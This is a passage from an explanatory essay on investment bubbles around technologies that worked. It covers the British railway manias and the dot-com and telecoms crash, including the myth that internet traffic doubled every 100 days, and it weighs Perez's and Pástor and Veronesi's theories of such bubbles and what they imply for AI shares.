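| 1842 | 1,939 | 24.7 | 5 to 6 | – | 62.4 | – |
| 1843 | 2,044 | – | – | 4.5 | 67.5 | 4.3% |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 30 | – | 6.1 | 88.5 | – |
| 1847 | 3,945 | – | – | 8.4 | 167.3 | 7.3% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 72.9 | 38 | 12.7 | 245.8 | 1.83% |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 111 | – | 20.5 | 297.6 | – |
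| 1858 | 9,542 | – | – | 22.8 | 325.4 | 3.06% |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 153.5 | 88 | 26.4 | 348.1 | – |

Between 1845 and 1850, while share prices were collapsing, passenger numbers and revenue both more than doubled. But the capital invested nearly tripled, so annual revenue per £100 invested fell from £6.90 to £5.20, before paying for coal, wages and repairs. The railways worked and were useful, and customers paid to use them, but this didn't hold up share prices because the extra revenue was too small relative to the extra capital invested.

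By 1855 the railways were again taking in £6.90 of revenue for every £100 invested. Ordinary shareholders benefited less than this suggests, because holders of railway bonds and preference shares (which receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shares get anything) had a prior claim. Those securities paid an average of 5% in 1850, with almost no defaults, so investors could do quite well from them even during the crash. In 1855 *The Economist* still called the railways "an honour to our age and country" as machinery but "great failures" commercially.

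### Lines that nobody built, and lines that nobody needed

Odlyzko says that companies never built about half of the mileage that Parliament authorised during the 1840s mania. Government figures put the unbuilt share a little lower, at 39%. Captain Douglas Galton, an official at the Board of Trade, recorded that by the end of 1858 trains were running on 5,712 of the 9,397 miles authorised from 1844 to 1847 (Galton, in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*). Lines authorised later were less likely to open. Companies had opened 88% of the mileage authorised in 1845, 49% of that authorised in 1846 and 23% of that authorised in 1847.

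Shareholders in these unbuilt railways may have been better off than if the lines had gone ahead, because they lost their deposits but avoided most of the later calls for payment on their shares. Surveys and parliamentary expenses cost little compared with construction. The lines that were built could do more damage, because many competed with existing railways.

Campbell and Turner measured how much competition grew. They calculated the shortest rail route between every pair of stations listed in *Bradshaw's*, the standard railway guide, then removed one stretch of line at a time and calculated the routes again. They counted a stretch as a monopoly if removing it left passengers with no other way to make the affected journeys by rail. The share of stretches that were monopolies fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850, and to 18% among those that had existed in 1843. Some of the alternative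 routes may have been long detours, so passengers probably gained less choice than these percentages imply. But railways with slower or longer routes did cut fares to attract customers.

The new lines also reached less promising places. Districts that got their first station between 1843 and 1850 had much smaller populations than those that already had one.

Campbell and Turner think the managers' decisions to expand were reasonable. They compare the railways' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves everyone worse off. Shareholders as a group might have been best off if no company had expanded, but once rivals were building, a company that didn't build risked losing its traffic. On this account, the losses were partly a by-product of the technology's rapid spread, and some of what shareholders lost went to passengers in cheaper fares and more trains.

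### Arthur Smith and the missing profits

Many people preferred a simpler explanation. In 1848 Arthur Smith claimed in a pamphlet, *The Bubble of the Age*, that railways were making no profits at all. He said companies were paying dividends out of money raised from investors for construction, so the dividends would stop when the new money did.

That prediction failed. Yearly investment in railways fell from £43.9 million in 1847 to £9.9 million in 1851, but the major lines that Smith had attacked kept paying dividends, though at a reduced rate. Smith was mostly repeating what another pamphleteer, Richard Cort, had said in the 1830s about lines that later prospered.

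Smith had some grounds for suspicion. In early 1849 investigators showed that George Hudson, the "Railway King" and the industry's most powerful man, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Other companies used misleading methods that were not always illegal, because accounting standards didn't yet exist. Odlyzko describes a company that has 100 miles of railway and is building 200 more. When 250 miles are open, it counts the profits from all 250 but pays dividends only on the capital that built 150, because the shareholders who financed an unfinished branch aren't yet entitled to any. If the open network earns 3% on its cost, the company can pay 5% for a while. Companies sometimes did this openly, with their shareholders' approval.

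Such tricks hid the poor results for a time, but Odlyzko argues that they didn't cause them. Corruption doesn't seem to explain why the lines cost so much, because the average cost of construction stayed at about £35,000 a mile after the crash, when shareholders were watching closely and had brought in professional accountants. Odlyzko also cites two accounting historians, Arnold and McCartney, who checked about three dozen references to fraudulent accounting in histories of the mania and found that none held up. He thinks there were more real cases of fraud than their work might suggest, but blames the losses on bad forecasts. He sees Hudson as a convenient scapegoat for investors who didn't want to examine their own mistakes.

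### The 1860s, when the fraud was real

By 1860 almost every town wanted a railway, or a second one, but hardly anybody wanted to buy ordinary railway shares. Contractors, lawyers and financiers instead sold bonds and preference shares in new lines that had little or no ordinary capital to absorb losses. They also used "Lloyd's bonds", IOUs that a railway issued, supposedly for work already done, to get around Parliament's limits on borrowing. As a result, even well-informed observers such as Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, didn't realise how much money was going into railways.

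In May 1866 Overend, Gurney, a giant finance house that dealt in short-term debt, failed and set off a panic. Railway shares had already been falling, and they dropped again in early 1867, when investors discovered that some of the largest and most respected railways were also in trouble. The declines were much smaller than those of the 1840s, but they shocked people who had thought these shares were stable.

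This time the accounts were badly distorted. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway had doubled its capital between 1856 and 1866, to £16 million, while its revenue grew by only half. To keep up a dividend of around 6%, its directors charged track maintenance to the budget for building new lines. They also hid a bank debt of about £500,000 by taking out loans for a day or two whenever the half-yearly accounts were due. After shareholders forced the board out in 1867, the company had to suspend its ordinary dividend. The new chairman, Samuel Laing, later told shareholders that they would have been better off burning the £4 million than spending it on extensions.

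Railways worked despite the fraud. The network grew from 10,433 miles in 1860 to 15,537 in 1870. Over the same decade, by Ville's figures, annual passengers rose from 153.5 million to 322.2 million and annual freight from 88 million tons to 167 million. The Brighton line itself was prosperous again within about six years.

### How far the example reaches

The railway mania of the 1840s was clearly a bubble around a working technology, but it doesn't show that the technology behind any other bubble works, or even that it probably does. All three railway manias involved the same technology in the same country, so they are closer to one case than to three. Railways are also well known today partly because they succeeded, so they may not be typical of technologies that attract bubbles.

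People in the 1830s could not have picked out the winners from the excitement alone. The boom that financed the railways also financed a rush of new banks, which ended badly. Promoters also had high hopes for steam carriages, meant to run on ordinary roads, but their investors were disappointed. Odlyzko notes that the economist John Ramsay McCulloch, who was sceptical of both railways and steam carriages in 1832, was right only about the carriages.

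Anyone could check whether trains carried people quickly by going to Liverpool and riding on one, but it was much harder to predict whether railways would be profitable. During the mania of the 1830s, McCulloch and Mill both thought that railways would be very useful to society but doubted that investors would make money from them. They were right about the usefulness and wrong about the profits from that decade's lines, though the same doubts would have served investors well in the 1840s.

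## What happened to the internet when the dot-com boom collapsed?

A century and a half after the railway mania, investors lost money on the internet in much the same way. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the web browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the index peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, a loss of $4.4 trillion. It reached its low in October 2002, about 78% below the peak, and did not regain that peak, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018.

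Two industries collapsed in those years, for different reasons. The dot-coms sold goods or advertising on websites, while telecoms companies built the networks that carried the data. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, estimates that American dot-coms made only $10 billion to $20 billion of real investment, compared with $150 billion in telecoms. Like the railway totals, these figures leave out share prices. An index of 400 dot-coms rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% of its value in nine months.

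### Retailers that sold at a loss

In 1999 the online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million, as much as the toy chain Toys "R" Us took in on a single day. Toby Lenk, the chief executive of eToys, said the company was "losing money fast on purpose" to build its brand. Many dot-coms likewise planned to sell cheaply, grow quickly, and wait for costs to fall as volume rose.

In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us and about 257 times eToys' revenue for 1999. That value was also about 20 times the $376 million that Toys "R" Us earned that year, so even if eToys had taken over its rival's entire business at the same profit, its shares would only have been reasonably priced. By November the shares had fallen from $86 to $6.25, and the company could no longer raise the money it needed to survive. It shut down in March 2001, after its shares had dropped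 to 9 cents.

The eToys website worked, in that people could order toys on it. Sales had been growing very fast, but the company never made a profit.

Amazon had the same plan and survived. Chi Onwurah, in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (2026), lists it among a few companies with enough money to buy out potential rivals and keep growing. Investors in early 2000 would not necessarily have picked it. They valued a customer of the web portal Yahoo at three times a customer of Amazon, because they expected online advertising to be less competitive than online retail. Goldfarb and Kirsch think this expectation was right, but Yahoo didn't win the advertising market. An investor could therefore be right about the internet, and about which kind of internet business would be most profitable, and still choose the wrong company.

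Odlyzko calls the dot-coms "a roaring success" for society because by 2008 Yahoo alone, though ailing, had more than paid for all the failures. He is comparing Yahoo with the modest sums that dot-coms actually spent, so his verdict does not account for the losses of investors who bought shares at high prices, such as eToys at $86.

### More fibre than anyone needed

The companies that built the telecoms networks lost much more real money. Global Crossing, which ran an international fibre-optic network, and WorldCom, a long-distance phone company that also owned the internet network UUNET, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Nortel and Lucent, which made network equipment, lost about 99% of their stock-market value.

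In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a set of slides from December 2002, Odlyzko compares what the American companies built with what their customers used. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre increased fivefold, and engineers learned to send many more colours of light down each strand, which raised the capacity of a single fibre about 100 times. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Odlyzko explains the crash by saying that "technology successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans".

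Demand grew only fourfold because the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network. Companies had assumed an extremely high growth rate for internet traffic, then applied it to the rest of the network's traffic. The shares and growth rates below come from Odlyzko's slides, and the last column shows the result of four years of growth at those rates.

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001, if the 1997 total is 100 |
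|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, as many people in the industry believed, the internet row would have reached about 250,000. Total demand would have grown around 2,500 times, and the 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that American fibre could not possibly meet demand within a few years, which was a sensible conclusion given his traffic figures.

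In 2001 most users still connected through modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, so long-distance capacity wasn't what held them back. Odlyzko estimates that all the traffic on American internet backbones (the main long-distance routes) averaged roughly 300 billion bits per second in 2002, when one fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 billion. He thinks roughly $100 billion of the spending on long-haul fibre was wasted, apart from some indirect benefits.

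### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The growth claim was true for a while. Odlyzko estimates that American backbone traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 112 days. Growth then slowed. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who was working at the phone company MCI, wrote in a November 1997 email that traffic on MCI's backbone was growing by 100% a year, down from 500% the year before. The email is included on a page of traffic statistics at Columbia University.

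The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months or so spread widely only after it had stopped being true. Odlyzko (2010) traces one trail of citations in *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported in a paper that, by UUNET's estimate, internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The department took the figure from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited it to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, later wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days.

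If traffic doubles every 100 days, then after *t* days:

traffic = starting traffic × 2^(*t*/100)

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 2^3.65, or about 12.6 times, in a year. In three years it grows nearly 2,000 times, compared with 8 times for traffic that doubles once a year. Odlyzko estimates that American backbones carried between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes in December 1997. At the claimed rate, they would have carried 5 to 8 million terabytes in December 2000. He estimates they actually carried 20,000 to 35,000 that month.

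Anyone could have noticed a problem with the claim without a company's data. In the 2001 paper *Internet growth*, Odlyzko applied the common version, that traffic doubled every three months, to the well-documented traffic of late 1994. At that rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million by the end of 2000. Even if the world had 500 million internet users, each would have been using 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. That is more than 50 times the top speed of the modems most of them owned, which they typically used for less than an hour a day.

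Part of the confusion came from mixing up traffic and capacity. In May 2000 O'Dell said at Stanford that UUNET's network capacity doubled every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that its capacity was growing eightfold a year but traffic was only doubling. A company can install cables much faster than customers fill them, so growth in capacity is weak evidence of growth in demand. The capacity figures were also inconsistent. O'Dell said at Stanford that the network grew tenfold a year, but his slides showed growth of about sevenfold. Odlyzko worked backwards from the tenfold rate and found that in mid-1994 UUNET's network would have amounted to about 2,000 miles of ordinary office-grade line, too little to cross the United States once.

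Yu (2010) defends O'Dell in *off-topic*. She remembered the statement as a description of UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to accuse someone of misleading the public because a short burst of growth didn't last. That may excuse the original remark, but not the claim by UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years.

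Some in the industry believed that building more capacity would itself create traffic. The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman wrote that "capacity actually creates demand in this business" and recommended shares in bandwidth companies "at any price". The Swiss academic network SWITCH published records of its link to the United States, which provide a good test of this idea. The link was badly congested in late 1998, when SWITCH tripled its capacity. Traffic briefly grew a little faster, then returned to its usual trend. In 2000 SWITCH increased capacity nearly fivefold, again with little effect on growth. Traffic from the United States grew by an average of 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001.

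### Why the correction didn't spread

Coffman and Odlyzko had published the correct growth rate for internet traffic, about 100% a year, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* in October 1998. That was still very fast, since phone traffic was growing about 10% a year. The paper forecast that data traffic would overtake voice traffic in the United States around 2002 if the trends continued.

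In 2010, Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had thought of the 100-day claim at the time. Those who had joined small companies in the late 1990s had often taken it seriously, because they had seen their own traffic grow rapidly and assumed that others had too. Engineers with longer experience at large networks mostly knew it was false, because they could see how much data UUNET exchanged with other networks and they talked to its equipment suppliers. But they rarely said so in public. Odlyzko reports that some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and that the claim also helped managers win bigger budgets. Executives at Genuity, a smaller network company, worried that admitting to ordinary growth would make people think they were losing customers to faster-growing rivals.

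Odlyzko had a similar experience at AT&T, where he then worked in the research laboratory. The company's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At a meeting at the end of 2000, he persuaded the division's managers that it only about doubled each year. AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling rather than shrinking, yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. Some had believed in such rapid growth, and the story of a shrinking share had been a good way to get money from head office.

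Global Crossing said internet traffic was doubling each year, while WorldCom said it was growing tenfold. Outside investors who noticed the gap had at least one reason to ask which company was wrong.

### Lending customers the money to buy

Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, was an engineer at one of the suppliers that failed. Her company made boxes that increased the capacity of high-speed internet networks. It told investors that in a gold rush the safe business is selling shovels, and that they needn't worry about ordinary measures of profit.

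Equipment suppliers often lent customers the money to buy their equipment, which is known as vendor financing. Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment and sells it for $100 million to a network company, which pays with a loan from the supplier. The supplier reports a $40 million profit, but so far it is down $60 million in cash. If the network company finds enough subscribers or can borrow elsewhere, it repays the loan and the supplier receives its profit in cash. If the network company goes bankrupt and repays nothing, the supplier loses both the $60 million and a customer. The supplier's other customers are probably in trouble too, because they all relied on the same traffic forecast.

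Onwurah writes that everyone got paid during the boom. When it ended, the cycle reversed. The first big sign of trouble at her company came in 2001, when American Express suspended the company's credit cards. Some months later the company filed for bankruptcy, and she lost her job and her right to live in the United States.

She blames debt and circular financing, not faulty equipment, and sees the same arrangements among AI companies. Her account is one person's memory of one unnamed company, and she uses it to argue that governments should plan for an AI crash, but it fits Odlyzko's figures. Even customers who paid cash would have cut their orders once they realised how much unused capacity they had. Better equipment added to that unused capacity, because each improvement let the existing fibre carry more.

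### The internet during and after the crash

People used the internet more every year while the shares were falling. In the table, American traffic is Odlyzko's estimate for December of each year. World traffic is an estimate by Cisco, a network equipment maker, taken from Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*. One petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

| Year | US backbone traffic (petabytes a month) | World internet-protocol traffic (petabytes a month) | US broadband lines at year end (millions) | Online share of US retail sales |
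|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5–8 | 12 | – | 0.2% |
| 1999 | 10–16 | 28 | 2.8 | – |
| 2000 | 20–35 | 84 | 7.1 | – |
| 2001 | 40–70 | 197 | 12.8 | – |
| 2002 | 80–140 | 405 | 19.9 | – |
| 2004 | – | 1,477 | – | 2.0% (last quarter) |
| 2009 | – | – | 81 | 4.0% |
| 2010 | – | – | – | 4.3% |

Between December 2000 and December 2002, a period that includes most of the telecoms collapse, American internet traffic roughly quadrupled. Cisco's figures show faster growth than Odlyzko's, but they cover the whole world and rest on assumptions about how much people use the network. Cisco also had an interest in high numbers, so Odlyzko's figures are safer to rely on. Neither series supports the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, and traffic did not keep doubling every year either. Data Center Knowledge quotes Odlyzko's finding in mid-2008 that growth appeared to be slowing, despite widespread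 claims that it was speeding up.

The broadband counts come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, and include any line faster than 200,000 bits per second. Diverse's *FCC Releases Data on High-Speed Internet Access* reports 7.1 million lines at the end of 2000, up 158% that year, which implies about 2.8 million at the end of 1999. In 2002, the year Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, the number rose by 55%, according to Datamation (2003). The figure for 2009 comes from In Compliance's *FCC releases decade of data on high-speed internet access*. Households connected more slowly than the boom's promoters had suggested, but they kept connecting. The FCC's *Internet Access Services* (2012) counts 7 residential lines per 100 households in June 2001 and 65 in June 2011.

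The number of internet hosts, meaning computers with their own address on the network, also kept rising, from 109.6 million in January 2001 to 162.1 million in July 2002, according to Columbia University. One host can serve many people or none, so the count is only a rough guide to the number of users.

Online shopping grew from 0.2% of American retail sales in 1998 to 7.2% in 2015, according to the Department of Commerce. The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2010* reports that online sales grew by an average of 17.9% a year from 2002 to 2010, while all retail sales grew by 2.6%. Online sales nearly quadrupled in those eight years, which began just as the Nasdaq reached its low.

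### What the sceptics got right

People who doubted in February 2000 that eToys was worth more than Toys "R" Us were proved right within months. Doubts about the speed of change also proved largely correct. Lenk believed that traditional retailers would soon disappear, but ten years later they and other offline sellers still had more than 95% of American retail sales. In 2002 Odlyzko called "Internet time", the idea that everything happened faster online, a myth, and said new technologies still took about a decade to spread widely. The broadband figures for 2001 to 2011 fit that estimate.

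A sceptic who also concluded from the crash that people would lose interest in the internet would have been wrong on every measure in the table, as the data for 2002 already showed.

Doubts about business models proved less accurate than doubts about particular share prices. Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 many people saw no way to build a business on online search or online advertising. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had also criticised the advertising model, writing in 1998 that search engines funded by it would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and arguing for a search engine in the academic world. Their concern was the quality of the results, not profits, and they later used that model to build one of the most profitable companies of the next two decades.

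Odlyzko was right about traffic and the fibre glut, but he underestimated streaming video. In the 2002 slides he predicted that people would download files rather than stream video, and correctly noted that internet costs at the time did not threaten Blockbuster, the video rental chain. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010, and streaming video eventually became the largest source of internet traffic.

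## Why do bubbles form around technologies that work?

Railways and the internet both worked, and many people who invested in them paid far too much. Economists explain this in different ways. Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology, thinks economies normally pay for major new technologies through speculative frenzies. Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argue that share prices can soar and collapse even if investors make no mistakes. Goldfarb and Kirsch look for the conditions in which investors are likely to become too optimistic.

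### Perez's five revolutions

Perez's theory builds on the older idea that economies grow in long waves. In 1925 the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff described swings of roughly 50 years in prices, interest rates and output. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later argued that clusters of inventions caused these swings, as Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) recounts. During the Nasdaq boom of the late 1990s, Perez came to see finance as crucial too. She added its role to the explanation and set out her theory in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*.

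She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies, products and industries that can transform the whole economy. She thinks no single invention is enough. The cluster generally includes a cheap input, such as oil, and new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and much cheaper.

Perez counts five revolutions since the 1770s. The starting dates in the table come from *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024). She named the golden ages in an interview, *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025). The crises come from the same interview and Daily Maverick.

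| Revolution | Began | Crisis | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1770s | Canal mania, 1790s | – |
| Steam and railways | 1830s | Railway panic, 1847 | Victorian boom, 1850–73 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | Recession, 1890s | Belle Époque, 1871–1914 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1910s | Crash of 1929 | Post-war boom, 1950–73 |
| Computing and the internet | 1970s | Crashes of 2000 and 2008 | Not yet |

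A technological revolution begins when the industries of the previous one run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers. Their profits come under pressure, and investors look for something new. Perez uses "financial capital" for people and institutions that hold wealth as money or securities and can move it quickly, and "production capital" for businesses that make particular goods and have factories and skills to protect. Nobody yet knows which uses of the new technology will be profitable, so financiers fund most of the early experiments.

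Perez calls these early decades the installation period. Financiers back new companies, which force older industries to modernise or fail. Financiers also fund new infrastructure faster than the rest of the economy can use it. The period ends in a frenzy and a crash.

Perez calls the next stage the turning point, a period of recession or slow, uneven growth. By then many people have lost their jobs or found that their skills are worth less, and populist leaders gain support. In the deployment period that follows, production capital takes the lead and businesses spread the technology through the economy.

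Perez thinks the golden age arrives only if governments restrain finance and the new monopolies, and help more people share in the gains. She credits the post-war boom partly to strong unions, the welfare state and home ownership, because they helped create the customers that mass production needed.

### What Perez says about AI

Perez sees AI as a continuation of the computing and internet revolution, not as a sixth revolution, as she told Wladawsky-Berger some years ago (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In her 2024 essay she explains that AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors, and that all of them mechanise mental rather than manual work. She writes that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution", but she still expects AI to transform or eliminate many industries.

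Perez compares AI to plastics. In the 1930s manufacturers began producing polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber, which soon spread to every industry. They displaced many skilled workers and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. Still, she treats plastics as part of the mass-production revolution, which began with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. She likewise places electricity within the steel revolution, because electrical equipment and long-distance cables required cheap steel. She allows that AI could prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps in biotechnology and new materials.

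Her classification affects what the theory predicts for AI shares. Daily Maverick gives AI its own installation period and argues that it is nearly over, partly because AI spending by the biggest cloud companies has roughly doubled in a year to almost $1 trillion. But by Perez's dating, the computing revolution has already had its frenzy and its crash. She told Lebdioui that governments responded to the crashes of 2000 and 2008 with "free money to continue the casino". On that view, the AI boom would be the latest round of a very long period of speculation. Her comparison with plastics doesn't imply a bubble, since she mentions none around plastics.

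She seems to expect a crash. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a column first published by the Financial Times. She warned that the end of an AI bubble could cause much wider instability, because capital markets now favour speculation over productive investment and the world's debts exceed three times its annual output.

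Other writers who use long-wave theories classify AI differently. An essay in American Affairs treats the computing wave as exhausted and considers whether new technologies could start another. If economists who share Perez's general approach disagree about whether AI belongs to the end of one wave or the start of the next, the approach is little help in predicting when AI shares will fall.

### How well the history fits

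Perez's pattern rests on five cases, and the fifth is unfinished. She also chose technologies that had transformed the economy, so her list can't show how often frenzies form around technologies that don't. Some events also don't fit the pattern well. Britain's third railway mania came in the 1860s, in the middle of her Victorian boom, when, according to the pattern, speculation should have given way to steady deployment.

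The dates in Perez's scheme are flexible too. She told Lebdioui that the turning point of the steel revolution included a recession in the 1890s, but she dated the revolution's golden age from 1871. That may have been a slip, since her scheme puts the golden age after the turning point.

The computing revolution poses a larger problem. Carlota Perez told a conference in February 2011 that the internet revolution was in its middle period and had already been through its overinvestment, according to a summary on her website's *Interviews and Podcasts* page. In February 2020 she was still discussing the turning point. The site's *Articles and Blogs* page lists a June 2022 article in which she asked why the installation period had lasted so long and gave six reasons, chiefly the rise of China and a global financial system that had become detached from production. By October 2025 she was saying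 that both the installation period and the turning point were the longest on record.

Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) puts a whole revolution at 50 to 60 years. Perez dates the computing revolution from 1971, so by that measure it should end between 2021 and 2031, though its golden age has yet to begin.

The delay between crash and golden age also varies too much to be useful for forecasting, even for someone who accepts the theory. By the dates in the table, it lasted three years after the 1847 crash and 21 years after the 1929 crash, and it has lasted at least 26 years since the 2000 crash.

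The theory has been more useful for judging whether a technology will survive a crash. In March 2002, while the Nasdaq was still falling, the economist W. Brian Arthur used it to argue that the information revolution's main expansion was still to come, according to a quotation on Carlota Perez's website. The growth of broadband and online shopping over the next decade supported his argument, though the fairer society Perez hoped for did not follow.

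### How uncertainty can raise a price

Perez thinks speculators lose touch with reality during a frenzy. Pástor and Veronesi have offered two explanations that don't require this. The simpler one, from their 2003 and 2006 papers, is that the usual formula for valuing a growing company gives a higher price when investors are less certain about its growth (Advisor Perspectives, *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, 2025).

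Suppose a company pays out all its profit, and investors want a return of 10% a year. If its profit grows by 2% a year forever, its shares are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times next year's profit. If profit grows by 8% a year, they are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.08), or 50 times. Investors who think the two rates equally likely should pay the average of the two values:

(12.5 + 50) / 2 = 31.25 times next year's profit

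Now suppose investors learn that growth will be 5%, halfway between the two rates. The shares are then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times profit. The price has fallen by 36%, even though investors' average growth forecast is still 5%. The news rules out both 8% and 2% growth, and the chance of 8% had added much more to the price than the risk of 2% had taken away.

The effect is smaller but still there if investors consider growth rates of 2%, 5% and 8% equally likely from the start, so it doesn't depend on their discovering a rate they had thought impossible. The shares are then worth 27.5 times profit. The price falls by 55% if growth turns out to be 2%, falls by 27% if it is 5%, and rises by 82% if it is 8%. So investors lose money in two cases out of three, even though the original price was fair. Someone who looked only at the losing cases would probably call many of them bubbles.

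The formula exaggerates the effect because no company can grow by 8% a year forever. Small changes in assumed growth also change the result greatly when growth is close to the return investors want. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the shares are worth almost 56 times profit. An analyst could therefore justify nearly any price by assuming a small chance of very fast growth. The calculation shows that a high price can be reasonable even if it later falls, but it doesn't show that any particular high price was reasonable.

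Advisor Perspectives concludes that AI companies' shares will become cheaper relative to their profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. That could happen even if AI turns out to be about as important as investors expected on average.

### Why success could make shares fall

Pástor and Veronesi's other explanation is more surprising, because good news about a technology can eventually lower the price of its shares. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which everyone is rational and a new technology has just appeared.

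If the whole economy adopted a new technology, average productivity would change by an unknown amount, and at first a rise and a fall are equally likely. Adopting it everywhere at once would be reckless, but ignoring it could mean missing a gain. So a few small companies try it while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Pástor and Veronesi compare this to dating someone before deciding whether to marry them.

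The small companies' results gradually show how productive the technology is. After a fixed period, the economy decides whether to adopt it on a large scale, and can't reverse the decision. It adopts only if the estimated gain in productivity clears a hurdle:

hurdle = −ln(1 − *k*)/*A* + ½(*c* − 1) × *A* × *u*²

Here *k* is the share of capital lost in converting to the new technology, *c* is how strongly people dislike risk, *u* is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and *A* is roughly the number of years left to benefit from it. In the standard version of the model, conversion costs 10% of capital. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) puts the hurdle at about 4 percentage points of productivity a year. By the formula, only about half a point of that covers the cost of conversion. The rest compensates for the risk of adopting an uncertain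 technology.

This risk changes as adoption becomes more likely. While only a few small companies use the technology, its failure would barely affect most people. Investors can protect themselves by spreading their money across many investments, so they don't demand a higher return for holding the shares. But once the whole economy is likely to depend on the technology, a disappointment would make nearly everyone poorer. The shares would lose value just when people most needed the money, and spreading investments would not help. Economists call this systematic risk. Investors want a higher return for bearing it, so they pay less for the shares.

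Good news about the technology therefore raises share prices by increasing expected profits, but also pushes them down by making adoption more likely, which increases the return investors want. Early on, when adoption is still unlikely, the effect on profits is larger. Suppose good news raises a company's expected growth from 5% to 6% a year, while the return investors want rises only from 10% to 10.2%. The shares go from 20 to 23.8 times next year's profit. If similar news arrives when large-scale adoption is close, the return investors want might jump from 10% to 12%. The shares would then fall from 20 to 16.7 times next year's profit, despite the higher expected growth.

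Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of this economy. The technology was adopted in only about 2% of them. In those histories, the ratio of the new companies' share prices to the capital invested in the companies rose and then fell. The decline lasted five years on average, but less than 2.6 years in a tenth of those histories. In the other 98%, the ratio fell gradually without a boom.

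The investors in the model never expect a loss. They can't tell whether they are living through a technological revolution, and they earn a fair return on average across all 50,000 histories. The bubble appears only because historians later pick out the rare histories in which the technology succeeded.

The model fits AI poorly because it assumes that the new companies gain nothing when the rest of the economy adopts the technology, since they already use it and don't own it. Pástor and Veronesi give the example of Amazon, which used the internet early but couldn't charge other retailers for going online. AI developers and chipmakers sell to the businesses that adopt AI, so wider adoption brings them revenue that could outweigh the extra risk.

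### The evidence from American railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American share prices from 1992 to 2005, using the Nasdaq to represent companies with the new technology and the New York and American stock exchanges to represent the rest. They date the large-scale adoption of the internet to 2002, when both groups of shares reached their lowest point.

The model predicts that the new companies' shares will become more sensitive to the market as a whole. Investors call this sensitivity beta. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall by 20% when the market falls by 10%. The Nasdaq's beta doubled between 1997 and 2002. Over the same period, the volatility of its prices tripled, while volatility on the other two exchanges doubled. Productivity growth in the United States accelerated sharply after 2002, as the model predicts it will once businesses have adopted the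 technology.

Their other test covers American railways from 1830 to 1861. Share prices fell before and during 1857. Railway shares fell further than others, and their beta rose sharply in the 1850s and dropped right after 1857. Pástor and Veronesi think this fits large-scale adoption around 1857, soon after railways began to expand west of the Mississippi.

These results agree with the model, but they don't rule out ordinary panic. Nobody can observe the probability that an economy will adopt a technology, so the dates of adoption depend heavily on the share prices that the model is meant to explain. The United States also had a severe banking panic in 1857, which would have made shares fall and fluctuate whatever people thought of railways.

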